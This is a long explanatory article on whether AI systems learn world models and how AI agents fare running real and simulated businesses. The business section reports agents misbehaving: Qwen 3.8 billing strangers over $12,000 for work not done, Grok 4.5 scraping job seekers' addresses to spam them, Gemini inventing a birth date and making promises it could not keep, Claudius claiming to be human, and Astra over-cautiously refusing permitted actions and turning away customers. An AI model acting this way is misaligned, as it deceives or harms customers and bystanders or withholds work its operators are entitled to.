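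Later work strengthened the finding. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network uses a simpler code, recording each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". They could change its moves by adding and subtracting lists of numbers. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found evidence of the board's layout in seven different language models.

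So predicting the next token can produce a world model, but it doesn't always, even in Othello. A second version of Othello-GPT was trained on about 110,000 championship games, in which people played to win, and 5% of its top choices were illegal moves.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that counting legal moves is a poor test. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

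For a better test, they took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them, written as compass directions such as "N" or "SW". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One set of routes followed the shortest path, another varied it to imitate traffic, and the third was random. Networks trained on each set gave a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path for 97% of new trips.

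The new tests cover longer sequences of turns. When a taxi can reach the same corner by two routes, on its way to the same destination, its legal continuations are the same either way, so a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both routes. Vafa and colleagues call the test of this compression. A second test, distinction, checks that the network accepts different continuations at different places. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with the legal turn the network rated least likely.

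| Training routes | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction, precision (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 100% | 51% |

The researchers also drew the map implied by the routes that the random-walk network produced. Their program used real streets wherever it could, but still had to add streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers across other streets. As a check, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

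Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disagree about the random-walk network. They looked inside it, as Li and colleagues had done with Othello-GPT, and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell so from the network's internal numbers at least 90% of the time. When they altered those numbers to move the taxi to another intersection, the network usually chose a correct turn for the new location. They argue that the network instead fails to keep track of where it is on the map. The representations of thousands of intersections overlap, and on long rides far from the destination the signal for the true position weakens until the signal for a wrong one can exceed it. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test.

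Their best evidence comes from strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move. This raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours from 63% to 72%, though more than a quarter of the detoured rides still failed. A ride can fail because the model has a bad map or because it loses track of its position on a good one. The difference matters for a forecast, because more training on long rides might fix the second problem.

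However, the reply does not hold for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the taxi's position from the shortest-path network at only 13% of intersections, and from the network trained on shortest paths with traffic at only 17%. The traffic network has 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the random-walk network. The difference in results came from the training routes, which were more varied and more numerous for the random-walk network.

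This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get world models from recordings of competent people. Real drivers mostly take sensible routes, so their records contain few wrong turns or recoveries. The same pattern appeared when Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves on two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on champions' games failed at once.

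Different training also helps. Teoh and colleagues trained an ordinary network with six passes through the random walks instead of one. It produced valid routes 85% of the time when random detours replaced 75% of its turns, compared with 74% in the original study. The figure rose to 95% when they added a second training task, in which the network predicts its own next internal state from the current one and the next turn. This task encourages the network to summarise the journey so far instead of searching back through it. Compression rose only from 0.65 to 0.71, so the map was still imperfect.

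### Kepler without Newton

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover, such as a falling apple. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits makes the same advance.

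They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. Then they applied what they call an inductive bias probe. They gave the network a small new task, let it learn from a few examples, and examined its answers for the remaining cases, without looking inside the network. If the network has a world model, situations with the same true state should get the same answer, and situations with different states should usually get different ones. Because one task could mislead, they repeated this with many small tasks whose correct answers depend only on the true state.

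For orbits, the true state consists of the masses and the planets' relative positions and velocities. Across 100 small tasks, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The researchers also trained it to predict the force on a planet, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which makes no physical sense. For a simple method that received the true state, the formula was Newton's law every time.

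A planet's path alone is not enough to work out the size of the force on it. The force depends on the planet's mass, and the path contains no information about that mass because the simulation ignores the pull of the planets on one another and on the sun. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network two correct forces from each test system. In another version they rescaled the forces so that mass did not matter, and the predictions were still poor, so the missing information about mass does not explain the failure.

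They also applied the probe to Othello and found that networks tended to treat different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. This shortcut was all the training task required, but it was still useful. A transformer trained on move lists went on to learn to judge which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a network that learned the same task without that earlier training.

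Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to Vafa and colleagues' decision to cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treat each bin as a separate token, like a word. The network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it learned this badly. Because it represented distance poorly, it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, using more internal numbers to represent each bin barely helped, and the benefit of adding data diminished.

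They fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network now represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, so it had found Kepler's solution. The forces became equally clear only when the researchers let it see no more than the last two positions. Two positions are enough because Newton's law gives, approximately,

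next position = 2 × current − previous − GM × (Δt)² × current / r³

where positions are measured from the sun, M is the sun's mass and Δt is the time between observations.

The network that could see 100 positions predicted better than the one restricted to two. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured Kepler's answer, and the network arrived at Newton's only because people who already knew the physics had limited it to two positions. Two were enough because every sun in this experiment had the same mass. If the masses varied, as they did in the original study, the network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly the sun pulls.

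### Language models that simulate a household in text

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict the results of actions in text-based simulated worlds, where an agent writes an action, such as opening a drawer, and the model writes what happens. They trained two open models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on tens of thousands of recorded sessions. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, both predicted the exact response more than 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples and no extra training, was right 77% of the time.

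They also tested whether plans made inside the simulation worked outside it. With the seven-billion-parameter model, actions that agents chose in its simulated household succeeded in the real ALFWorld 96% as often as actions chosen there directly. The rate was 67% in WebShop, an online shop with varied search results. Accuracy improved steadily with more data and larger models, which supports scaling, but the gains depended on how varied the recorded behaviour was.

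The simulated household was also easier to predict than a real one. ALFWorld is a program with fixed rules, and the researchers gave the model a full description of the starting state, which can include the contents of closed drawers.

### Why realistic video can have wrong physics

Video records things that text leaves out, such as how a cloth folds, so a network that generates convincing video might have learned a good deal of physics. Kang, Yue and colleagues tested this in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), using simulated films of balls that roll, fall and collide. When speeds and sizes lay within the training range, larger models and more data made the predictions almost perfect. Predictions for new combinations of familiar elements improved as the training set included more combinations. For speeds and sizes outside the training range, scaling did not help. The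 models seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a rule, and they matched examples by colour first, then by size, speed and shape. That order is nearly the reverse of what physics requires, because colour does not affect how a ball falls.

Tests on real scenes gave a similar result. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a collection of filmed events that involve solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. A model is given the start of each event and has to generate the rest. Because no two pourings of paint are identical, the researchers filmed every event twice, and a model gets a perfect score if its videos differ from the real ones no more than the two real films differ from each other. The best model scored less than a third of that. OpenAI's Sora made some of the most realistic videos but was among the worst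 at physics. Across the models, realism and physical accuracy were unrelated.

A model can generate convincing video without modelling the world accurately, for several reasons. Training usually averages the error over the whole picture. In a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a ball 20 pixels wide covers about 0.03% of the area, so putting it in the wrong place can add less to the error than blurring the grass. (LeCun's objection to predicting every pixel starts from a similar point.) A film also needs only one believable future, whereas a robot has to predict the one that follows from its own action. Finally, a world model has to keep track of objects that are out of sight. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, call current video designs "stateless", in contrast to classic world models, which maintain an explicit state. If a cup passes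 behind a box and the earlier frames drop out of the model's memory, the cup may not come out the other side.

Google DeepMind has made larger claims for its newer systems. In 2025 its researchers reported that Veo 3, a video generator, could do many things nobody had trained it to do, such as tracing the edges of objects and solving simple mazes. These new abilities came from a general method. But some of the results counted the best of several attempts, and a robot that generated several predictions of what would happen next would still have to work out which one was right.

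Genie 3, also from Google DeepMind, responds to actions. According to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), a Chinese retelling of an English article, a user can walk around a generated snowy mountain at dusk for several minutes and make it rain. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains the method behind such systems. One network compresses each frame into a short code z, another infers from unlabelled video what action a could have led from one frame to the next, and a third learns to predict

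z_(t+1) = F(z_t, a_t)

The tutorial points out that F draws from a learned range of possible futures and is not a model of physical dynamics. That range could in principle match reality closely, but nothing in the design guarantees correct physics, so people have to test for it.

A good test of a world model is whether skills practised inside it work in the real environment. Dreamer 4, another Google DeepMind system, learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing. It practised inside that model, then found diamonds in the actual game, which takes thousands of actions in a landscape that is new each time. So a learned simulator can be accurate enough to be useful. But Minecraft's rules never change, and the recordings came from the same game the system was tested on.

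Physics-IQ's scores are for generators released by early 2025, and newer ones are probably better, though it is hard to say by how much. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists fragmented evaluation and prediction errors that compound over time among the field's persistent problems. Wang and colleagues want to replace scores for visual quality with tests of whether objects persist and causes have the right effects.

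### What carries over to much larger systems

The networks in the taxi and orbit experiments learned from a single kind of record. A large language model has also trained on physics textbooks, so it does not need to infer Newton's law from a list of positions, but it may still fail to apply the law. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models could have stated the law. This is weak evidence, because the test covered only five solar systems and the prompt did not mention that the values were forces. The models are also more than a year old.

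An earlier test of language models, in the 2024 study, had a similar result. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, and its compression score was only 0.21. Current models may well do better, particularly if they reason at length before answering or write down the rules they find, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3.

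These experiments show that excellent prediction is not proof of a world model and that adding parameters does not reliably produce one, but they don't set a limit on what scaling can achieve. Researchers can't simply repeat the tests on a household robot. Vafa and colleagues could measure compression because they had a complete map, and Beckmann and colleagues could search for each intersection because they had a list of them, but nobody has a list of the possible states of a kitchen. The detour test is easier to adapt, since someone can move the bowls, jam a drawer and watch what the robot does next.

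## AI agents running real businesses

Running a shop from a laptop involves no physical work, but it is hard in most of the other ways that working in a kitchen is. Customers and suppliers may lie, and the effect of a decision may take months to show up in the accounts. Even "make a profit" is a vague instruction, because it leaves open what to sell and to whom. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, puts language models in charge of real businesses. It also builds simulated businesses, where models have done far better than in the real ones.

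### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs launched a trial in which three leading models each ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The models had to think up the businesses themselves. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agent could start further agents to help it. It could not contact strangers uninvited. It had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot. The rules allowed no human help. After 77 hours all 15 businesses had lost money, as the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) show:

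| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Astra came first by spending little. It would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help. It also took the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs wrote that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". An agent that did nothing at all would have kept its $5,000 and beaten all three models, so the ranking is a poor measure of business skill.

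Most of Claude's revenue came from energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. The funeral business took $338 from two orders but lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. All of the trial's sales came through Google ads. Of the people who clicked on Claude's ads, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical shop run by people. Claude made 11 sales, which implies roughly 650 clicks. At 4%, the same number of clicks would have produced about 26 sales. At the same average price, that would have added about $940 in revenue, nearly enough to cover the total loss of $1,013. But a three-day-old shop with no reviews would probably fall short of 4% whoever ran it.

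Gemini was the most independent of the three and completed tasks that the others passed to a human. It also promised customers things it did not yet have, and twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form. Claude refused to invent one, calling it "a false statement about identity". A human shopkeeper would have entered a real date, so some of the agents' trouble came from using a web built for people and had little to do with commercial judgement.

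Andon Labs concluded that the models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The trial is better evidence that they cannot yet do it than that they are getting close. It was short and took place in the Christmas season, and five businesses per model are too few for a firm ranking. Andon Labs apparently did not test people with the same money and 77 hours. Many people would also have lost money, since a new business pays for advertising before any customer comes back.

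The published losses also leave out the cost of running the models, which can be much larger than what the agents spend. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300 and a computer for 72 hours. Together they spent about $360 on transactions, used about $2,800 of computing and earned nothing. They were told to make as much money as possible, and some behaved much worse than the models in MMM-Bench. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers over $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Muse chose to stay idle for more than 40 hours in a row. MMM-Bench's ban on contacting strangers may have prevented some of this behavior among its models.

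### The shop in Anthropic's office

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the longest-running test, a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. Andon Labs built the system, and a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius. The shop lost money. Staff goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and for a time it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In a second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. By December 2025 the shop rarely had a week at a loss, and the business had also opened in New York and London.

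The newer models account for only part of the improvement, because Anthropic also upgraded the harness. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, compare suppliers in a browser and take payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Anthropic did not train any model to be a shopkeeper, though, so whatever the models contributed came from general progress.

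Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to stop Claudius from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same model as Claudius and tended to miss the same problems, so it was a much weaker check than a program that verifies proofs.

People could still fool the agents. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague mentioned a 1958 law that bans trading in onion futures. During a vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, then announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them act like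 a friend instead of a trader. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters testing the agent had manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

Anthropic notes that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so the shop's environment became less messy while the agent improved. The improvement still seems real. In June, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months the shop was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could now do much better. Petersson sells such systems and gave no figures. An office shop is also easy to run in one important way, because its customers walk past the fridge every day and the agent doesn't have to find them.

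### A café without a stove

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of hiring, ordering and nearly everything else except making and serving the coffee. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that the café had sold over $5,700 worth of food and drink but had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the first two weeks more favorably. Neither article shows whether the café could cover its costs, because early spending includes equipment that a new café has to buy before it opens.

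Ordering went badly. Barista Kajetan Grzelczak says in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* that it "isn't really her strong suit". In Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026), the agent bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

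Gemini could presumably have explained, if asked, that people don't put canned tomatoes in a fresh sandwich, but the agent failed to apply that knowledge to the order. Similarly, other models could state Newton's law but predicted the forces on a planet badly. The baristas' objections also show that some of the common sense used in running the café came from people.

Andon Labs also has an AI-run store in San Francisco. Slashdot relays an SFGate report that the store was losing money fast, and that SFGate's visitor in September 2026 found no customers and nothing useful for sale. The visit came three months after Petersson's remark about the office shop. Unlike the office shop, the store had to attract strangers, as the MMM-Bench businesses did.

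### Large profits in simulation

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, manages stock and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ended the year with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and the record had been rising by about $822 a month. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn $63,000. If the record kept rising at the same rate, models would need almost five more years to reach that amount.

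Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, built a harder simulation at Princeton. An agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertisements, funding research and negotiating with large clients. In simplified form, customer i subscribes if

perceived quality_i ≥ required quality_i(price)

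The agent can't see either side of this inequality and has to infer both from who signs up, who cancels and what people complain about. Customers' demands change over time, and competitors raise customers' expectations. The agent must also spend on research weeks before it sees any benefit.

Claude Fable 5 finished its best run with $12.6 million and GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million. Both wrote programs to analyse the company's records, and Fable 5 used one to forecast its cash under different cancellation rates. But each model had three runs, and Fable 5 went bankrupt in one and Sol in two. Thirteen of the 16 models never finished above $1 million. A simple set of fixed rules, with no language model, made $15.8 million. The comparison slightly favours the rules, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions in the simulator and reported the best one.

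GPT-5.6 Sol allows the most direct comparison between simulated and real business. In simulation, it made millions in CEO-Bench and $9,619 in Vending-Bench 2. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, it had a live phone app with 61 users and 24 hours to grow the business. It gained five users and earned no revenue.

The difference in duration explains some of this contrast. When Chen and colleagues shortened their simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested ended with more cash than it started with. They attribute this to weak short-term planning. The result also means that a loss after one day, or after 77 hours, is weak evidence of how a business would do over a year.

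### What the simulations leave out

The simulations supply the customers. In CEO-Bench, potential customers arrive at random, at a rate that rises with advertising and reputation, and a single number for quality represents the product. Chen and colleagues had found no reliable way to judge a model's ideas for changing a product. A real founder has to find something people want and then get them to notice it. Sol got stuck on the second step, making several sound changes to the app's code but spending most of its day looking for a way to reach new users.

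Petersson gives a different main reason in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. Real customers could talk to the agent, which "created all of these strange scenarios". Vending-Bench 2 has since added dishonest suppliers, but its designers had to think of each kind of trick in advance, and they would probably never have thought of onion futures. Simulated people can also be too easy to persuade. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model playing the supplier may reward an agent's unrealistic promises. They used fixed formulas for almost everything instead, which prevents this, but their simulated customers never do anything new.

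The simulations also leave out most laws and paperwork. CEO-Bench omits compliance, security and fundraising, while the real agents had to deal with terms of service, identity forms and minimum wages. Claudius, for example, offered somebody a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Time also passes quickly in simulations. A year in Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent learns the result of a decision soon after making it, whereas the agents in the real trials spent much of their time waiting.

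The simulations are a useful test of whether an agent can keep to a plan through months of noisy results, and the best models have improved at this. Their failures in real businesses probably have more to do with finding customers and dealing with people.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, and then fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form,

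P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

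The horizon refers to the amount of skilled work in a task, not how long one can safely leave an agent alone, and the 27 hours apply to tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The exact figure is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models have since passed 5 hours, so progress did not depend on the easier range.

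The best reason to expect AI agents to get better at running businesses is METR's 2025 finding that success rose about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. If that holds generally, agents will take longer to become good at messy tasks but will improve at them at about the same rate. However, the tasks METR tested were far tidier than running a café. By November 2026, models were also improving at work that is hard to score, but they still fell short on open-ended tasks, which did not surprise the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, according to Newsroom America.

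### A lasting gap or a delay?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the horizons estimated for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant and the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, messy work would only trail the tests by about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the METR trend.

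That is the strongest evidence for a lasting gap, but it covers only four months, and Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on other tests. Agents were also improving quickly at internal work. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed unaided 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March.

The way companies train models could also make the gap last. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, but a business's results come slowly and depend a lot on luck. The 15 businesses in MMM-Bench made only 12 sales between them. If developers rewarded models for profit after three days, the least active agents would get the largest rewards, and to reward a year's profit they would have to wait a year for each result. Developers can train models in simulations instead, but the models would get little practice at whatever the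 simulations leave out.

AI agents' trouble with running an established shop is better read as a delay. The office shop went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year, with no special training, although people still stocked its shelves. The evidence on starting a business among strangers does not yet favour either reading, because nobody has repeated the same trial with successive models. To test this, Andon Labs could run MMM-Bench for a year at a time with each new generation of models, and with people who start with the same $1,000.

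## Learning by predicting video: the Predictive Vision Model and JEPA

Most of the systems described so far learned to predict a label, the next token or a demonstrator's next movement. Some researchers think neural networks should instead be trained to predict how a scene develops, because a network can do that well only if it learns something about how objects behave. Piekniewski built such a system two years before he forecast an AI winter. Yann LeCun has since left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion to pursue another version of the idea.

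### Piekniewski's Predictive Vision Model

*Unsupervised Learning from Continuous Video in a Scalable Predictive Recurrent Network* (Piekniewski, Laurent and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Predictive Vision Model (PVM). Most of the team worked at Brain Corporation, a robotics company in San Diego, and the US military research agency DARPA partly funded the work. They complained that ImageNet's labels depend on knowledge that is not in the picture. Its "airplane" photographs include a cockpit and the view from a cabin window, which look very different and which people connect only because they know what an aeroplane is. The team wanted a task that a one-year-old could manage, and chose following a moving object.

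The PVM is a pyramid of 350 small networks, or units. Software cuts each video frame into 256 tiles, and each unit on the bottom level receives one tile as a list of 108 numbers, P_t. The unit compresses its inputs into 49 numbers, H_t, and uses those to predict what its tile will contain in the next frame:

H_t = σ(W_h × [P_t, F_t, C_(t−1)])

predicted P_(t+1) = σ(W_p × H_t)

Here W_h and W_p are the unit's parameters, and σ keeps every number between 0 and 1. F_t holds a few simple facts about the tile, such as how much it has just changed and how wrong the last prediction was. C_(t−1), the context, consists of the 49-number summaries that the unit, its neighbours and the units above it produced a moment earlier. When the next frame arrives, the unit adjusts its parameters to reduce its own squared error.

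The context makes good predictions possible. If a ball is about to roll into a tile, the tile's own pixels don't show this, but the neighbouring unit's summary can. Each unit on the second level does the same job with the summaries of four units below it, and the levels continue up to a single unit that covers the whole frame and sends its summary to all the others. Each unit learns from its own error, so no error signal has to travel back through many layers, as it does in ordinary deep learning. The designers thought this would make the system easy to enlarge.

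The researchers tested the PVM on film of a green basketball, stop signs and one researcher's face, with shadows, glare and changing light. Each unit had an extra output that learned from labelled film to mark where the object was. After 39 million training steps, the PVM tracked all three objects better than the leading tracking programs on all three measures. In a second experiment, it first trained on unlabelled film for 50 million steps. The researchers then froze everything except the extra outputs, which they trained briefly on labelled film. The PVM tracked slightly worse than before but still did better than the other programs in many cases, so it had learned most of what it needed by predicting. It could also steer a robot to a green ball in a simulated room and in a real office.

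The comparison gave the PVM an advantage, however, because it had trained on roughly 10 to 20 minutes of labelled film of the object it had to follow, whereas the rival programs can follow almost any object after being shown it briefly. A program can also track a ball without knowing what it is for or what happens when it reaches the stairs. The results show that predicting video produces useful features, but these fall far short of the common sense the team hoped for. Piekniewski (2016), in *PVM is out*, described tracking as just something the team could measure and not its end goal.

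### What became of it

The team guessed that a robot would need a PVM 100 to 1,000 times larger to behave robustly in unrestricted surroundings. In *Predictive Vision Model*, a set of slides from after he left Brain Corporation, Piekniewski (2017) gave a research plan whose last two steps were both "Scale up". So even this sceptic expected size to matter a great deal once the network had the right thing to predict.

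Todd Hylton, who had worked on the original, continued the research with Michael Hazoglou at the University of California San Diego. In *Saccadic Predictive Vision Model with a Fovea*, Hazoglou and Hylton (2018) made the system's field of view jump to whatever it was predicting worst, much as people's eyes dart to something unexpected. But with a real motorised camera, each turn changed the whole picture, which raised the prediction error and triggered another turn. The camera could swing back and forth between two tables indefinitely.

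Hazoglou and Hylton (2019) fixed this in *Integrating Motion into Vision Models for Better Visual Prediction* by calculating how each turn of the camera would shift the picture and giving the network the shifted version. Predictions improved substantially, and the camera was much less prone to loops. A system that moves has to account for its own actions, and here people supplied the geometry by hand. The new version had about 4,100 units, but each compressed its input into only 5 numbers, so it was hardly the enlargement the plan called for.

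By 2020 Piekniewski doubted the training goal itself. He wrote that it was not clear what it means to predict a video frame, because a frame is a long list of numbers and nobody has a good way to measure the distance between two such lists. If a man in a finely striped shirt moves sideways by the width of one stripe, a prediction that he would stay still gets nearly every pixel of the shirt wrong, even though he has hardly moved. Piekniewski concluded that researchers needed to rethink what they were trying to optimise, and LeCun's proposal is one way to do so.

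### LeCun's case against text and pixels

LeCun's first objection is that text contains too little information about the world. At a Paris conference, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two million bytes a second, that comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about 20 times as much data as the 1.4 trillion tokens of text that Chinchilla trained on.

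Counting bytes makes the gap look larger than it is. Most visual input repeats what was there a moment earlier, whereas a writer has already selected what matters in a text. Children born blind also learn that dropped cups fall. The leading language models train on much more text than Chinchilla did. The argument is stronger for things people rarely write down, such as the feel of a stiff tap.

He also objects to predicting every pixel. If a gust of wind is equally likely to blow a leaf left or right, a network that minimises its average squared error will predict a faint leaf in both places. Newer video generators avoid this blur by picking one possible future at random, but they still have to work out the position of every leaf, which someone crossing the garden doesn't need to know.

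### How a JEPA learns

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed a machine built around a world model. One module estimates the present state of the world, the world model predicts where a series of actions would lead, and another module scores the predicted result. Before it moves, the machine searches for the actions with the best score. LeCun wanted to stack several such models, so that one might plan to make tea while another planned the hand's path to the kettle, in more detail and over a shorter time.

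To train the world model he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Software hides part of a video clip. Call the visible part x and the hidden part y. An encoder network, E, turns each part into a list of numbers, called its encoding or embedding. A second network, the predictor P, receives the encoding of x and the position m of the hidden part, and estimates the encoding of y. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and the real encoding:

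error = | P(E(x), m) − E(y) |

The system never has to generate y, so if nothing in x helps predict where the leaves will be, the encoder can lower the error by omitting them from its representation.

The same freedom can lead to a failure that engineers call collapse, in which the encoder gives every clip the same encoding, making prediction perfect but the encodings worthless. A network that predicts pixels can't collapse this way, because it has no control over the pixels. The blog post *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), named after LeCun's paper, describes his two kinds of remedy. Contrastive training also uses mismatched pairs and pushes them apart, much as CLIP's training lowers the probability of the wrong captions. Regularised training adds a term to the error that penalises collapse.

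V-JEPA, Meta's version for video, relies on a different trick. It has two copies of the encoder, and training adjusts only the copy that encodes x. The copy that encodes y follows slowly, by a running average of the parameters:

θ_y,new = k × θ_y,old + (1 − k) × θ_x

where k is slightly below 1. Since the error can't move the targets directly, training has no quick way to pull them all together. This works in practice, but it does not rule out collapse, because identical encodings would still bring the error to zero.

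### V-JEPA 2 in two unfamiliar laboratories

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter encoder on over a million hours of internet video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The model plainly doesn't know far more about the physical world than a small child, as it should if hours of watching mattered most. Children also touch things and act on them, which LeCun's comparison leaves out.

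Internet video does not show what a robot's own actions do. So Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of unlabeled video of a robot arm, including failed attempts, along with a record of the arm's movements. The new predictor predicts the next encoding from the current one and the arm's movement.

To give the arm a job, somebody supplies a photograph of the desired result. The software encodes it as z_goal and searches for the movements a that minimise

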